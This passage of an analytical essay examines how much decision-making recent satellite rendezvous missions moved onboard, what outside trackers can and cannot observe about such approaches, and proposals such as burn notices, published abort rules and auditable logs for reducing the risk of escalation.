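True Anomaly has not published how long the second plan took or how large Puma's burn was. The new plan followed "in rapid succession", and the company contrasts decisions made in minutes with decisions made in days. The orbital equations give a rough idea of how fast the plan needed to be. If Puma's burn changed its speed by 1 m/s along its orbit, Puma would be about 3.3 km from its expected position half an hour later. That is manageable for a chaser that only has to stay within 10 to 20 km. In a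 docking approach from 100 m, the same burn would put the target 60 m out of place within a minute, and a plan from the ground would come too late.

The onboard tracking mattered even at 10 km, because a 3.3 km shift could move Puma by well over 10° in Jackal's view. Without closed-loop tracking, the team might have had to find Puma again before planning anything.

The 23-minute burn sequence doesn't show that Jackal planned its own route. The sequence probably lasted longer than one pass over a ground station, so Jackal would have needed several stations, a relay satellite or commands stored on board. Spacecraft routinely run stored commands, and running them is closer to following a script than to choosing a route.

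True Anomaly claims to be the first company to pursue an evading target in space "as part of a tactically responsive space mission". That qualifier narrows the claim a lot, because Victus Haze is only the second mission in the Space Force's series of such demonstrations. Puma's burns were a surprise, but unlike in a real encounter, both companies were working for the same customer, within boundaries it had set.

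Rogers told Payload to expect further missions in the following months "with more autonomy, more maneuvering". There appear to be no public reports of another Victus Haze pursuit as of early December 2026, although the Space Force may have flown later sorties without announcing them. In September, Tingley (2026) reported in *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* that US Space Command had held Apollo Maneuvers, its first live exercise with manoeuvring spacecraft.

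### Remora and Impulse's closer approach

Remora moved more decisions onboard than Jackal's pursuit did, but its target was much easier. The older Mira had been in orbit since November 2023 and no longer had enough propellant even to control its orientation. It could still contact its owner whenever its solar panels happened to catch enough light.

Impulse Space's *Starfish Space Completes Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission in LEO* (2025) describes a loop that ran on an extra computer aboard the newer Mira. In each cycle, a single ordinary camera photographed the target, and Starfish's vision software used the pictures to estimate the target's position relative to Mira. Guidance software then calculated a trajectory and commanded the thrusters. Navigation, guidance and control therefore all ran onboard.

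Berger (2025), in *Two space startups prove you don't need to break the bank*, reports that Impulse Space first handed its Mira spacecraft over to Starfish's team, which gave control to the onboard computer about 20 km from the target. The software then brought Mira to within about 1,250 m of the target.

The companies call the flight "fully autonomous", which is a fair description of the approach from 20 km to 1,250 m but doesn't cover the choice of target or the decision to begin. They have not explained whether people could have stopped the approach or what the software would have done if the camera had lost the target. The chaser also didn't need to know the target's orientation at 1,250 m.

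Starfish plans more human supervision for its next spacecraft, Otter, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Otter is a 300 kg servicer meant to dock with dead or failing satellites and take them out of orbit. Janes reports that it will do this with an "operator on the loop", which in engineering usage means someone who watches and can intervene but, unlike an operator in the loop, doesn't have to approve each step.

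Impulse Space's own approach went closer, though less was claimed for the software. It became public on 8 September 2026, but Impulse Space's *A Family Reunion* (2026) dates the close passes to July. The Mira that had flown Remora made its largest burn in February to bring its orbital plane nearer to that of a newer Mira, then made smaller burns throughout the spring. The first close pass was at about 820 m, and later ones came to just under 200 m (650 feet).

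The company credits its guidance, propulsion and mission operations teams for the result. In the same announcement, it describes only Remora as "fully autonomous". The months of gradual alignment would have suited planning on the ground, and Impulse Space owned both spacecraft, so it could have used position data from each. Onboard guidance could still have controlled the last few hundred metres. But distance is clearly a poor guide to autonomy, since the operator claims less autonomy for the approach that came six times closer.

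### A robotic servicer on its way to work

The Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched on 21 July 2026, will eventually have to make decisions about contact, which the other three flights avoided. SpaceLogistics, a Northrop Grumman subsidiary, owns and operates it, and the US Naval Research Laboratory built its arms with DARPA funding. Its first job is to attach small propulsion units to ageing satellites, including some belonging to Optus of Australia and SES of Luxembourg (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX launches novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission*, 2026).

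These satellites have no fittings for a servicer to hold, so the laboratory's engineers designed the arms to grip the structural ring, or the bolt holes, that once fastened each satellite to its rocket. Almost every satellite has one or the other, and both are strong enough to grip without damaging delicate parts. The Orbital Express client satellite, by contrast, was built for capture.

According to DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites lifts off* (2026), "autonomous controls running flight-safe software" will carry out operations close to a client satellite. This could mean that the software chooses when to grip the client, or only that it moves an arm smoothly after a person has approved the grip. The difference matters to the owner of a working communications satellite.

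Any evidence is still some way off, because the vehicle is spending about a year raising its orbit with electric propulsion. Demonstrations near other satellites begin only when it arrives, according to Winget (2026) in *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit*. Northrop Grumman places some of the autonomy later still. The vehicle has the onboard processing to support more autonomy "eventually", according to Military Periscope's *Northrop Grumman Launches First Mission Robotic Vehicle for Autonomous Space Missions* (2026). Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman* (2026) lists operations that use artificial intelligence among the vehicle's future roles.

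People are likely to keep deciding whether an approach is worth the risk, as they did for LINK, another servicer launched that month. Katalyst Space built LINK to capture NASA's Swift observatory and raise its decaying orbit. LINK began to spin out of control about three weeks after its launch on 3 July, according to *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*. NASA and Katalyst then called off the capture but still let LINK attempt an approach, and it later got close to Swift. They had to weigh what they could still learn from an impaired spacecraft against the risk to a telescope that had been working for more than 20 years. An onboard fault monitor could supply some of the facts for that decision, but it could not judge how much the telescope was worth.

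### Where the published scales are vague

Between 20 km and 1,250 m, Remora would score high on Proud and colleagues' scale for observing, orienting and deciding. Its score for acting depends on whether Starfish's staff could veto a burn before it happened, override it afterwards or do neither. The same uncertainty applies to Boeing's highest autonomy level for Orbital Express, at which controllers only watched.

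Jackal is harder to place because the scale measures how decisions are divided between people and computers, not between the ground and the spacecraft. If Mosaic calculated the new burns and an operator only approved them, the decision would have been largely automatic, but none of it would have been made onboard Jackal. For a chaser that may lose its radio link, where the computer is matters as much as how much it does.

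Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compare scales from other industries. On the scale for cars, which runs from 0 to 5, a car at Level 3 or 4 drives itself under limited conditions, and at Level 3 it may ask the person to take over. Remora fits the limited conditions well, with range to the target as the limit. But choosing between the two levels would require knowing what the software was supposed to do when it got into difficulty.

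The scale for aircraft also runs from 0 to 5, but it has separate levels for flying, navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. This suits spacecraft better because it separates choosing the mission from steering. But "navigating" includes knowing both the current position and the planned route. In the July pursuit, Jackal estimated the orbits and people planned the new route, so a single score for navigating would hide the most important division of work.

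In the NASA definitions that Hobbs and colleagues quote, automation follows preplanned instructions, while autonomy is the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. Under these definitions, Jackal's burns were automated. Remora was closer to autonomous, although its goal was narrow and people had chosen it.

Hobbs and colleagues wanted to measure whether autonomous software is ready to use and whether people have good reason to trust it. They worked in a group formed by the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. They argue that the usual readiness scale, which NASA developed for hardware, assumes that a human controller is in charge, so they added trust as a second dimension. They define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the system, and trustworthiness as how competent the system is, given its authority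 and the consequences of its actions.

Remora's software worked in orbit, which is strong evidence of readiness at that range. One successful approach to a partner's old spacecraft is much weaker grounds for letting the software approach someone's working satellite.

Hobbs and colleagues list the groups whose trust matters: the technology's promoters, its engineers and testers, the mission's operators, and the people who use the results. They don't include the target's owner. This makes little difference for the Mission Robotic Vehicle, because the target's owner is also the customer. But if a mission like Victus Haze were carried out against a foreign satellite, that satellite's owner would have the most to lose from a mistake and no say in how much authority the software had.

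### The case for more onboard decisions

True Anomaly makes the argument from speed most forcefully. In its account of the July pursuit, the company argues that the side that senses, decides and acts faster controls the encounter, and that a target will be gone if ground operators spend hours reacting by hand. The company sells both the spacecraft and the planning software, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but orbital mechanics supports much of it.

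Suppose the target burns at 1 m/s along its orbit, and the chaser wants to get back to its old position relative to the target within a quarter of an orbit of reacting. The delta-v it needs rises quickly with the delay:

| Delay before the chaser reacts | Delta-v to regain its position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 m/s |
| 5 minutes | 1.4 m/s |
| 30 minutes | 10 m/s |
| One 95-minute orbit | 25 m/s |

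An evader could use this to drain a slower opponent's fuel. The figures exaggerate the problem for a mission like Jackal's, which could settle for any position within 10 to 20 km instead of returning to the old one. They also don't show that an onboard computer has to react, since a ground team that responds within five minutes loses very little. But a team can respond that quickly only if it has a link at the right moment.

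Hobbs and colleagues argue for onboard autonomy because the number of satellites is outgrowing the supply of trained staff and ground stations. Each spacecraft has traditionally needed a control room of people, and operators cannot recruit and train them fast enough to keep doing this. A satellite that handles routine decisions needs fewer people and less radio time, so a small team can look after many. Victus Haze did not test this, because it had only two spacecraft, and each had a company's full attention.

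In a conflict, an opponent may also block the link. True Anomaly wants enough autonomy onboard that a chaser can keep track of its target without people becoming a "single point of failure". The argument is strongest for tracking and aborting, which have to work even if the link is lost, and weaker for starting a new pursuit, because a chaser on a passively safe path can usually wait.

### The case for keeping people involved

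Hobbs and colleagues support greater autonomy but also give reasons for limiting it. They describe autonomy as a transfer of "delegated and bounded authority" from people to a machine. Human operators bring values, ethics and an understanding of context that engineers don't build into control software, so trust in an experienced operator doesn't automatically extend to the software that takes over the job. Walter's description of True Anomaly's operators as the "judgments" reflects much the same idea, even though the company wants its spacecraft to do more.

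Human supervisors can make mistakes, just as onboard systems can, so adding one doesn't guarantee safety. According to research that Hobbs and colleagues review, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and so rely on it in situations it doesn't suit. After a visible mistake their trust falls sharply, and they may switch off a system that is usually right. A supervisor who sees only the chaser's own estimates may also be misled by them, as controllers watching DART's last minute would have been. Supervisors help most when they have independent information, such as ground tracking, and enough time to use it.

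The escalation argument concerns how the other side interprets an approach. As Breaking Defense points out, the same close manoeuvres can serve to watch a satellite, help it or, in a war, damage it. When a foreign satellite moves away from a chaser, its owner has probably noticed the approach and objects to it. Following it again may be a sensible way to get a photograph, but it also means continuing despite an apparent objection, which could have consequences far beyond the two satellites. Software programmed to stay with its target would follow every time, without any assessment of whether to continue after an objection.

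If the target's software also reacted by itself, the two satellites could go through several rounds of pursuit and evasion before anyone in either government had reviewed the first one. Michael Katz-Hyman feared a similar international incident after DART's collision. Victus Haze can't show how serious the danger is, because Puma's owner had agreed to the chase.

Operators could get most of the speed of onboard decisions, and still make the larger decision themselves, by delegating within limits. The ground might let a chaser recalculate its burns after the target evades it, as long as the chaser stays at least 10 km away, uses no more than 5 m/s of delta-v and stops if the target manoeuvres a second time. The onboard computer would do the urgent arithmetic, and people would decide whether the pursuit was still worth continuing. A run-time filter could enforce the distance limit, provided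 that the navigation is sound. But only the chaser's operators would know the limits, so the target's owner could not tell whether a spacecraft that kept coming back would stop.

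## What outside observers can and cannot see

Outside observers, including the target's owner, other governments, tracking companies and amateurs, usually have to judge an approaching satellite by its motion, because it sends telemetry only to its own operators. In October 2026 they could all follow Cosmos 2612, a Russian military satellite launched that April, as it closed in on ICEYE-X36, a US-registered radar-imaging satellite. Ukraine's armed forces work with ICEYE, the satellite's owner, but a Ukrainian official quoted in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (Novelly, 2026) said it was unclear whether they used this particular satellite.

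### Inferring burns from changes of orbit

Radars measure a satellite's distance by timing an echo, and telescopes measure its direction against the stars. Software then fits an orbit to the measurements. The US Space Force publishes many of these orbits as two-line element sets, short blocks of numbers that describe an orbit at one moment.

The tracking website Orbital Radar finds burns by comparing each new element set with the previous one. It allows for drag, sunlight and the uneven pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun, and flags any change larger than these would cause as a probable manoeuvre. The change in the orbit's size gives an estimate of the delta-v. In low orbit, a change of 1 km in average height corresponds to about 0.55 m/s.

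SatTrackCam Leiden's *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (2026), a blog post by the Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, used public orbital data to identify burns on 30 September and on 12, 15 and 16 October. The burns changed Cosmos 2612's height, period and orbital shape to match ICEYE-X36's. During the summer, Langbroek had thought the satellites' similar orbital planes might be a coincidence, but the burns changed his mind.

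LeoLabs, a company with its own radars, estimated that the satellites were more than 200 miles (320 km) apart on 15 October and about 3 miles (5 km) apart a day later. A steady drift would close that gap in a day if their orbits differed in height by only about 2 km.

Estimates of the closest distance vary much more. SatTrackCam Leiden gave 1 to 2 km on 17 October, and Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* (2026) gives less than 1 km. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) lists a pass at 26 m on 19 October. That figure is far too precise, because public data cannot resolve a gap of less than about 2 km, according to America 2.0's *Space War Watch* (2026), a newsletter's online tracker. The distance between two published positions can be calculated to the metre, but it still carries the errors in both.

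*Russia Just Did Something Menacing in Orbit* (Rabie, 2026) reports that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell found that Cosmos 2612 spent two days within 5 km of ICEYE-X36 and then moved 100 km away. The data can support this claim.

### How often radars look and how small a burn they can detect

A radar can detect a burn only when the satellite next passes over it. SpaceNews' *LeoLabs highlights on orbit maneuvers* describes a 2023 LeoLabs display that followed about 30 Chinese, Iranian and Russian spacecraft with six radar sites. After a spacecraft manoeuvred and crossed one of the sites, the display showed its new orbit and an estimate of when the burn happened. LeoLabs said in its *LeoPulse Infographic February 2023* that a satellite went unseen for about 45 minutes of each 90-minute orbit, for lack of radars in the southern hemisphere. LeoLabs initially had to track a satellite for three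 orbits after a burn to confirm it, but SpaceNews later reported that one orbit was often enough.

LeoLabs' *Delta Product Sheet April 2026* (2026) advertises 13 looks a day at high-interest objects, an average gap of less than 4.8 hours, and positions accurate to within 15 m. Thirteen evenly spaced looks would be less than two hours apart, so the 4.8-hour figure presumably describes the long gaps between clusters of passes. The company also says it detects more than 2,000 manoeuvres a day.

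The 15 m accuracy implies a rough lower limit on the size of burn such a system can detect, and this limit depends on the burn's direction. The table shows what the orbital equations give for a burn of 1 cm/s.

| Direction of burn | Largest displacement in one orbit | Burn that produces 15 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along the track | 171 m and still growing | About 1 mm/s |
| Up or down | 36 m, then back to zero | About 4 mm/s |
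| Sideways | 9 m, then back to zero | About 17 mm/s |

The practical detection limits are higher, because the radar has to be pointed at the satellite at the right time and a small change in drag can look like a burn along the track. *Satellite Manoeuvre Detection with Multistatic Radar* (da Graça Marto, Díaz Riofrío and colleagues, 2023) studied radio telescopes as extra receivers for radar echoes, which would improve tracking by adding viewpoints without new radars.

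Between observations, a spacecraft can also make manoeuvres that cancel out. In the earlier two-burn example, a chaser went from 1 km behind its target to 100 m in just under 24 minutes. It could make this approach, return and restore its original orbit within 48 minutes, using about 2.7 m/s of delta-v. Radar measurements taken only before and after would show the chaser at its predicted position.

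### When two satellites look like one

Telescopes have a different limit. Even at a good site, the atmosphere blurs a point of light into a spot about one arcsecond across, or 1/3,600 of a degree. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km away, that angle covers

36,000 km × 0.00000485 = 0.175 km

so two satellites less than about 175 m apart may look like one. A servicer could make its whole final approach inside that single dot. A telescope that corrects for the atmosphere can do better. With a mirror 1 m across, its theoretical limit at that distance is about 22 m.

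Low orbits are much closer, and an amateur can sometimes measure a gap there without elaborate equipment. On the evening of Friday 11 May 2007, Orbital Express's ASTRO was holding its position 10 m from NextSat when a computer failure triggered an automatic abort, and the two drifted apart. An observer on SeeSat-L, a mailing list for satellite watchers, reported that NextSat trailed by about half a degree at a range of about 600 km. Half a degree is 0.0087 radians, so the gap was

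600 km × 0.0087 = 5.2 km

which the observer rounded to 5 km. This method measures only the separation across the line of sight, so the real distance could have been greater.

Cowing quoted the estimate on 14 May and added that there had been "No word from DARPA". DARPA published its account of the failure on 15 May. Ted Molczan, an experienced amateur observer in Toronto, had been watching the pair since Saturday night, three days earlier. He told Clark that they were about a mile apart that night and about three miles apart on Sunday and Monday.

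Molczan could see how far apart the two spacecraft were, but not why. The mission plan included a later rendezvous from 7 km, so a gap of 5 km could have meant that the team had moved that exercise forward. The naked eye would also have missed the early part of the abort. It can separate two lights only if they are about one arcminute apart, which is about 175 m at a distance of 600 km, and ASTRO's planned retreat took it only 120 m from NextSat.

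### Brightness, radio, pictures and statements

A satellite's brightness changes as it turns and reflects sunlight differently. A regular flicker usually means it is tumbling, and a sudden change may mean it has turned to point a camera or an engine. The strength of a radar echo gives similar clues in darkness or through cloud. With either method, different turns can produce the same change.

Outside observers can learn more from radio signals about a satellite's activity than about its decisions. Its transmissions to the ground spread over a wide area, so outsiders can often receive them, and the change in frequency as the satellite passes helps to determine its orbit. Encryption usually hides the content. Commands sent to the satellite are harder to intercept. A 10 m dish transmitting at 2 GHz produces a beam about 1° wide, which is only about 10 km across at a distance of 600 km. A target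 a few kilometres from the chaser would be inside that beam and could detect the signal with a suitable receiver, but a listener on the ground would have to be near the dish.

Another satellite can photograph the pair, as Jackal photographed Puma. A good picture might show an open robotic arm or a docking, but each picture records a single moment. *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Axios obtained images related to the Cosmos 2612 approach.

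Governments know more than they publish and choose when to release it. In March 2025, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force said that commercial sensors had observed five objects manoeuvring around each other "in synchronicity and in control". A spokesperson then identified them as Chinese satellites and said the event took place in 2024. *China demonstrated 'satellite dogfighting,' Space Force general says* (Albon, 2025) reports both statements. Either a ground team or onboard software could have produced the motion Guetlein described.

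The Pentagon and ICEYE first declined to comment on Cosmos 2612. Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, later called the manoeuvres "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", while Russian officials called the accusation of arming satellites unfounded. In *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, Wall (2026) quotes the view that Russia was "demonstrating military prowess". All three interpretations fit the satellite's track. The burns are good evidence that the approach was deliberate, but much weaker evidence of its purpose. They also don't establish whether controllers or an onboard computer calculated the last of them.

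### Ground command and onboard decision, clue by clue

Some clues should weaken when decisions move onboard. In the table, "documented" means a published flight account shows the operators working without that step, and "inferred" means the loss follows from how the two arrangements work.

| Clue | Commanded from the ground | Decided onboard | Status of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns tied to station passes | A new burn follows a radio contact | A new burn can come anywhere on the orbit | Inferred |
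| Command signals | The ground transmits before each new step | The ground may transmit nothing after the start | Documented: DART could not receive commands |
| Pauses for approval | The chaser waits at hold points | The chaser may continue without waiting | Documented: Orbital Express flew with fewer stops, then none |
| Time between a target's move and the reply | Includes contact, planning and checking | Can be seconds or minutes | Inferred |
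| A person who can be asked why | A controller approved the burn | People approved the software and its limits | Inferred, with DART as partial evidence |

Even the documented cases cover only what the operators did. There seems to be no public example of an outside observer who relied on one of these clues and then lost access to it.

The link between burns and ground station passes was never very reliable. Operators can upload a burn hours before the chaser makes it, or send it through a relay satellite. Burns also work best at particular points, such as the top of an orbit or the place where two orbital planes cross, so a burn near a ground station may have nothing to do with the station. An outsider who knows a burn's time only roughly can learn little from how close it was to a pass.

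A chaser may also pause for other reasons, such as to wait for better light. Even at its highest autonomy level, ASTRO held at 10 m until it had the right communications. A ten-minute stop would probably fall between two radar observations.

Response time would be a stronger clue if outsiders could measure it. True Anomaly's ground team made its first plan for the July pursuit in under 30 minutes, but a tracking company with hours between observations could not distinguish a response after 30 minutes from one after 30 seconds. The target's owner might be able to, using sensors on the target. If the chaser matched a burn within a minute while it had no contact with the ground or a relay, the owner would have good evidence that software had made the decision.

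The loss in the last row is the most serious. A controller who orders a burn knows the reason for it, even if the government withholds that reason or lies about it. When software chooses the burn, its operators may have to recover the data before they can work out what happened. DART's operators took more than four days to learn that it had hit its target, and NASA withheld the full report. A learned policy makes the problem worse, because a recording of its inputs and commands doesn't include a written explanation of its choices. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy*, the 2025 paper by Hobbs and colleagues on learned satellite control, lists "opaqueness" as a barrier to trust for satellite operators, who have more information than outside observers.

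The date of an approach would remain almost as useful a clue to human intention under autonomous guidance, because people would still choose it even if the onboard computer calculated every burn. LeoLabs analysts noticed that Russia seemed to time some manoeuvres to coincide with American holidays, according to the tracking website KeepTrack. LeoLabs co-founder Ed Lu thought this was probably deliberate.

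### How a harmless manoeuvre could cause a crisis

If a chaser waiting 1 km behind a foreign satellite in low orbit makes a backward burn of 0.1 m/s, it drops, speeds ahead and passes about 360 m beneath the satellite some 50 minutes later. The cause could be a stuck valve or a safety abort, since one of the two aborts stored on the Cygnus cargo ship works this way. The operator may also have wanted a close look at the satellite, or had a more hostile purpose. Radar would measure the same orbit in every case, and the satellite's owner would have less than an hour to choose a response.

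Analysts described this danger before onboard guidance made it more pressing. *Escalation and Deterrence in Space*, by Harrison and colleagues, includes a crisis exercise with separate scenarios for escalation by accident, by miscalculation and on purpose. Egeli (2021), in *Space-to-Space Warfare and Proximity Operations*, connects close approaches with satellites that support nuclear command, where a misreading could have the worst consequences. The research abstract *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* adds that deterrence depends on clear signals. A burn that no person chose is hard to interpret, and a nervous government may take it for a signal.

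If both satellites are automated, their maneuvers can trigger each other in a loop. Suppose one satellite is programmed to stay at least 10 km from any visitor, and another is programmed to stay within 5 km of the first. They can't both follow their rules, so every burn triggers another until a person intervenes or one satellite runs out of propellant. Aaron Brynildson, a space law professor quoted by Novelly, says a collision becomes significantly more likely if both satellites move at once when they are less than about six miles (10 km) apart.

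The newsletter essay *The Orbital Flash Crash* describes a hypothetical chain reaction among satellites, named after the sudden market falls that trading programs can cause by reacting to each other. Two satellites predict a collision, dodge in the same direction, and have to dodge again. Other satellites respond to the new orbits. A government sees several foreign craft moving near a sensitive satellite and mistakes their safety manoeuvres for a coordinated approach. The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is.

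The technical half of the scenario has some support. The four satellites of NASA's Starling mission fly at the same altitude as SpaceX's Starlink constellation, and both groups manoeuvre automatically. NASA concluded that they would risk a collision unless someone compared their planned burns first. The problem was foreseeable years earlier, in 2019, when SpaceNews reported that Starlink satellites had made 21 automated avoidance manoeuvres since May and that operators still had no settled rule for which of two manoeuvrable satellites should move.

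Governments can also suspect a motive behind a commercial satellite's routine movements. China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites, and that the second satellite was manoeuvring continuously in a way China could not predict. The United States replied that it had not found a significant risk of collision, and no crisis followed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, reports that a Chinese source saw the encounters as possible probing. It argues that automated manoeuvres can leave governments no time for the consultations that space treaties expect.

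The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* asks who would be responsible if a machine's manoeuvre started an international crisis. The question is a good one, but the essay overstates how far autonomy has advanced. It describes Jackal as a vehicle that could decide on its own to approach a hostile system, whereas people replanned Jackal's pursuit from the ground. It also says a "massive light-time delay" makes human control impossible in geosynchronous orbit, but a signal takes only about an eighth of a second each way. Most of the delay comes from people studying the situation and getting approval.

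### How much outsiders really lose

Outsiders rarely saw the commands that ground controllers sent. The public did not even have XSS-11's positions. Foreign governments disagreed about the reason for the burns that brought Cosmos 2612 close, even though controllers in Russia may have ordered every one. This evidence suggests that moving decisions onboard makes an existing problem worse, and that most of the ambiguity would remain if ground controllers commanded every chaser again.

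Orbital mechanics also limits what any software can do, so long-range approaches remain fairly easy to follow, however the chaser makes its decisions. Software can't give the chaser more propellant or a stronger engine, and between burns the chaser follows a path that outsiders can calculate. Cosmos 2612's drift towards ICEYE-X36 gave warning while it was still hundreds of kilometres away. The last kilometre is much harder to follow, because a chaser 1 km away can cover 900 m in ten minutes, and a radar may not observe it again for hours.

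Software could even be easier to predict than a human controller, because a program with a few fixed rules should respond the same way each time, while a controller may be tired, under political pressure or trying to surprise someone. This consistency helps outsiders only if they know the rules or can observe enough approaches to work them out. It helps less with a neural network with thousands of weights, which may behave consistently and still be very hard to predict in a situation nobody has seen it face.

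### Notices, published rules and shared records

Giving notice of a manoeuvre is the most direct remedy, and it already works in a limited form. NASA's prototype for Starling lets operators screen planned burns in near real time before the satellites make them. The operators have good reason to take part because they want to avoid a collision. Notice is harder to get from the operator of a military chaser, who may want to hide where it is going.

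Onboard planning also makes advance notice difficult, because the operator may not know the burns ahead of time. A notice could instead state the limits the ground has set for the next few hours, such as a minimum distance and a maximum delta-v. This would reveal less than an exact plan, and observers could check the distance by radar. *The Orbital Flash Crash* proposes an even simpler system, a short list of standard messages such as "manoeuvre planned" or "unable to manoeuvre", with more sensitive details going only to accredited coordination services.

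Publishing abort rules would help when there is no time to send a message. If an operator had announced that its chasers always abort downwards and ahead, the satellite's owner in the earlier example would have an innocent explanation for the backward burn. The space station's partners follow common approach rules, and the Aerospace Corporation (2018), a US research organisation, recommended these as a model for other proximity operations. *Maneuvering Towards Safe and Responsible Rendezvous and Proximity Operations in Space* also favours standard profiles for encounters. However, a hostile chaser could imitate an abort, and a target's owner who knew the rule might be slower to react.

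A minimum distance is harder to fake. Brynildson told Novelly that no strict legal limit exists but that countries generally stay more than six miles apart. Available sensors could check a published limit at about that distance, because even public data can distinguish 5 km from 10 km. A limit of 500 m would be almost impossible for the public to check. Chow and Weeden (2020), in *Securing Our Military Satellites Against Shadowing Spacecraft*, debated whether countries should go further and declare keep-out zones guarded by "bodyguard" satellites. Guards might deter close approaches, but each would be another spacecraft manoeuvring at close range, and automatic guards could contribute to the loop that the zone was meant to prevent.

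Onboard logs could later show why the chaser made a burn. The Space Review calls for recording every autonomous decision in a secure form that commanders can audit once communications return. That would help commanders hold their own side responsible, but not help the target's owner unless the operator shared the record. Operators have strong reasons not to share it, since a detailed log also reveals how well the chaser's sensors work and what they were observing.

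A compromise would be to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log soon after an incident and show the log itself to an agreed investigator later. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would prove that the operator had not edited the log in the meantime. The log could still be wrong, as an unedited log from DART would have shown the spacecraft moving away from its target at the moment of impact. Investigators would still need independent tracking to compare with the log.

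In the first hour of a crisis, a telephone line between operators may be more useful than any of these records. *The Orbital Flash Crash* proposes a rapid incident channel so that an operator can explain an unexpected burn before another government treats it as hostile. D'Amico (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China could together develop ways to tell a debris impact from an attack. Such methods would be valuable if a satellite failed while a chaser was nearby. On 17 October, Langbroek, who expected a still closer pass within hours, warned that a failure of ICEYE-X36 would be very suspicious but difficult to blame on Cosmos 2612 with certainty.
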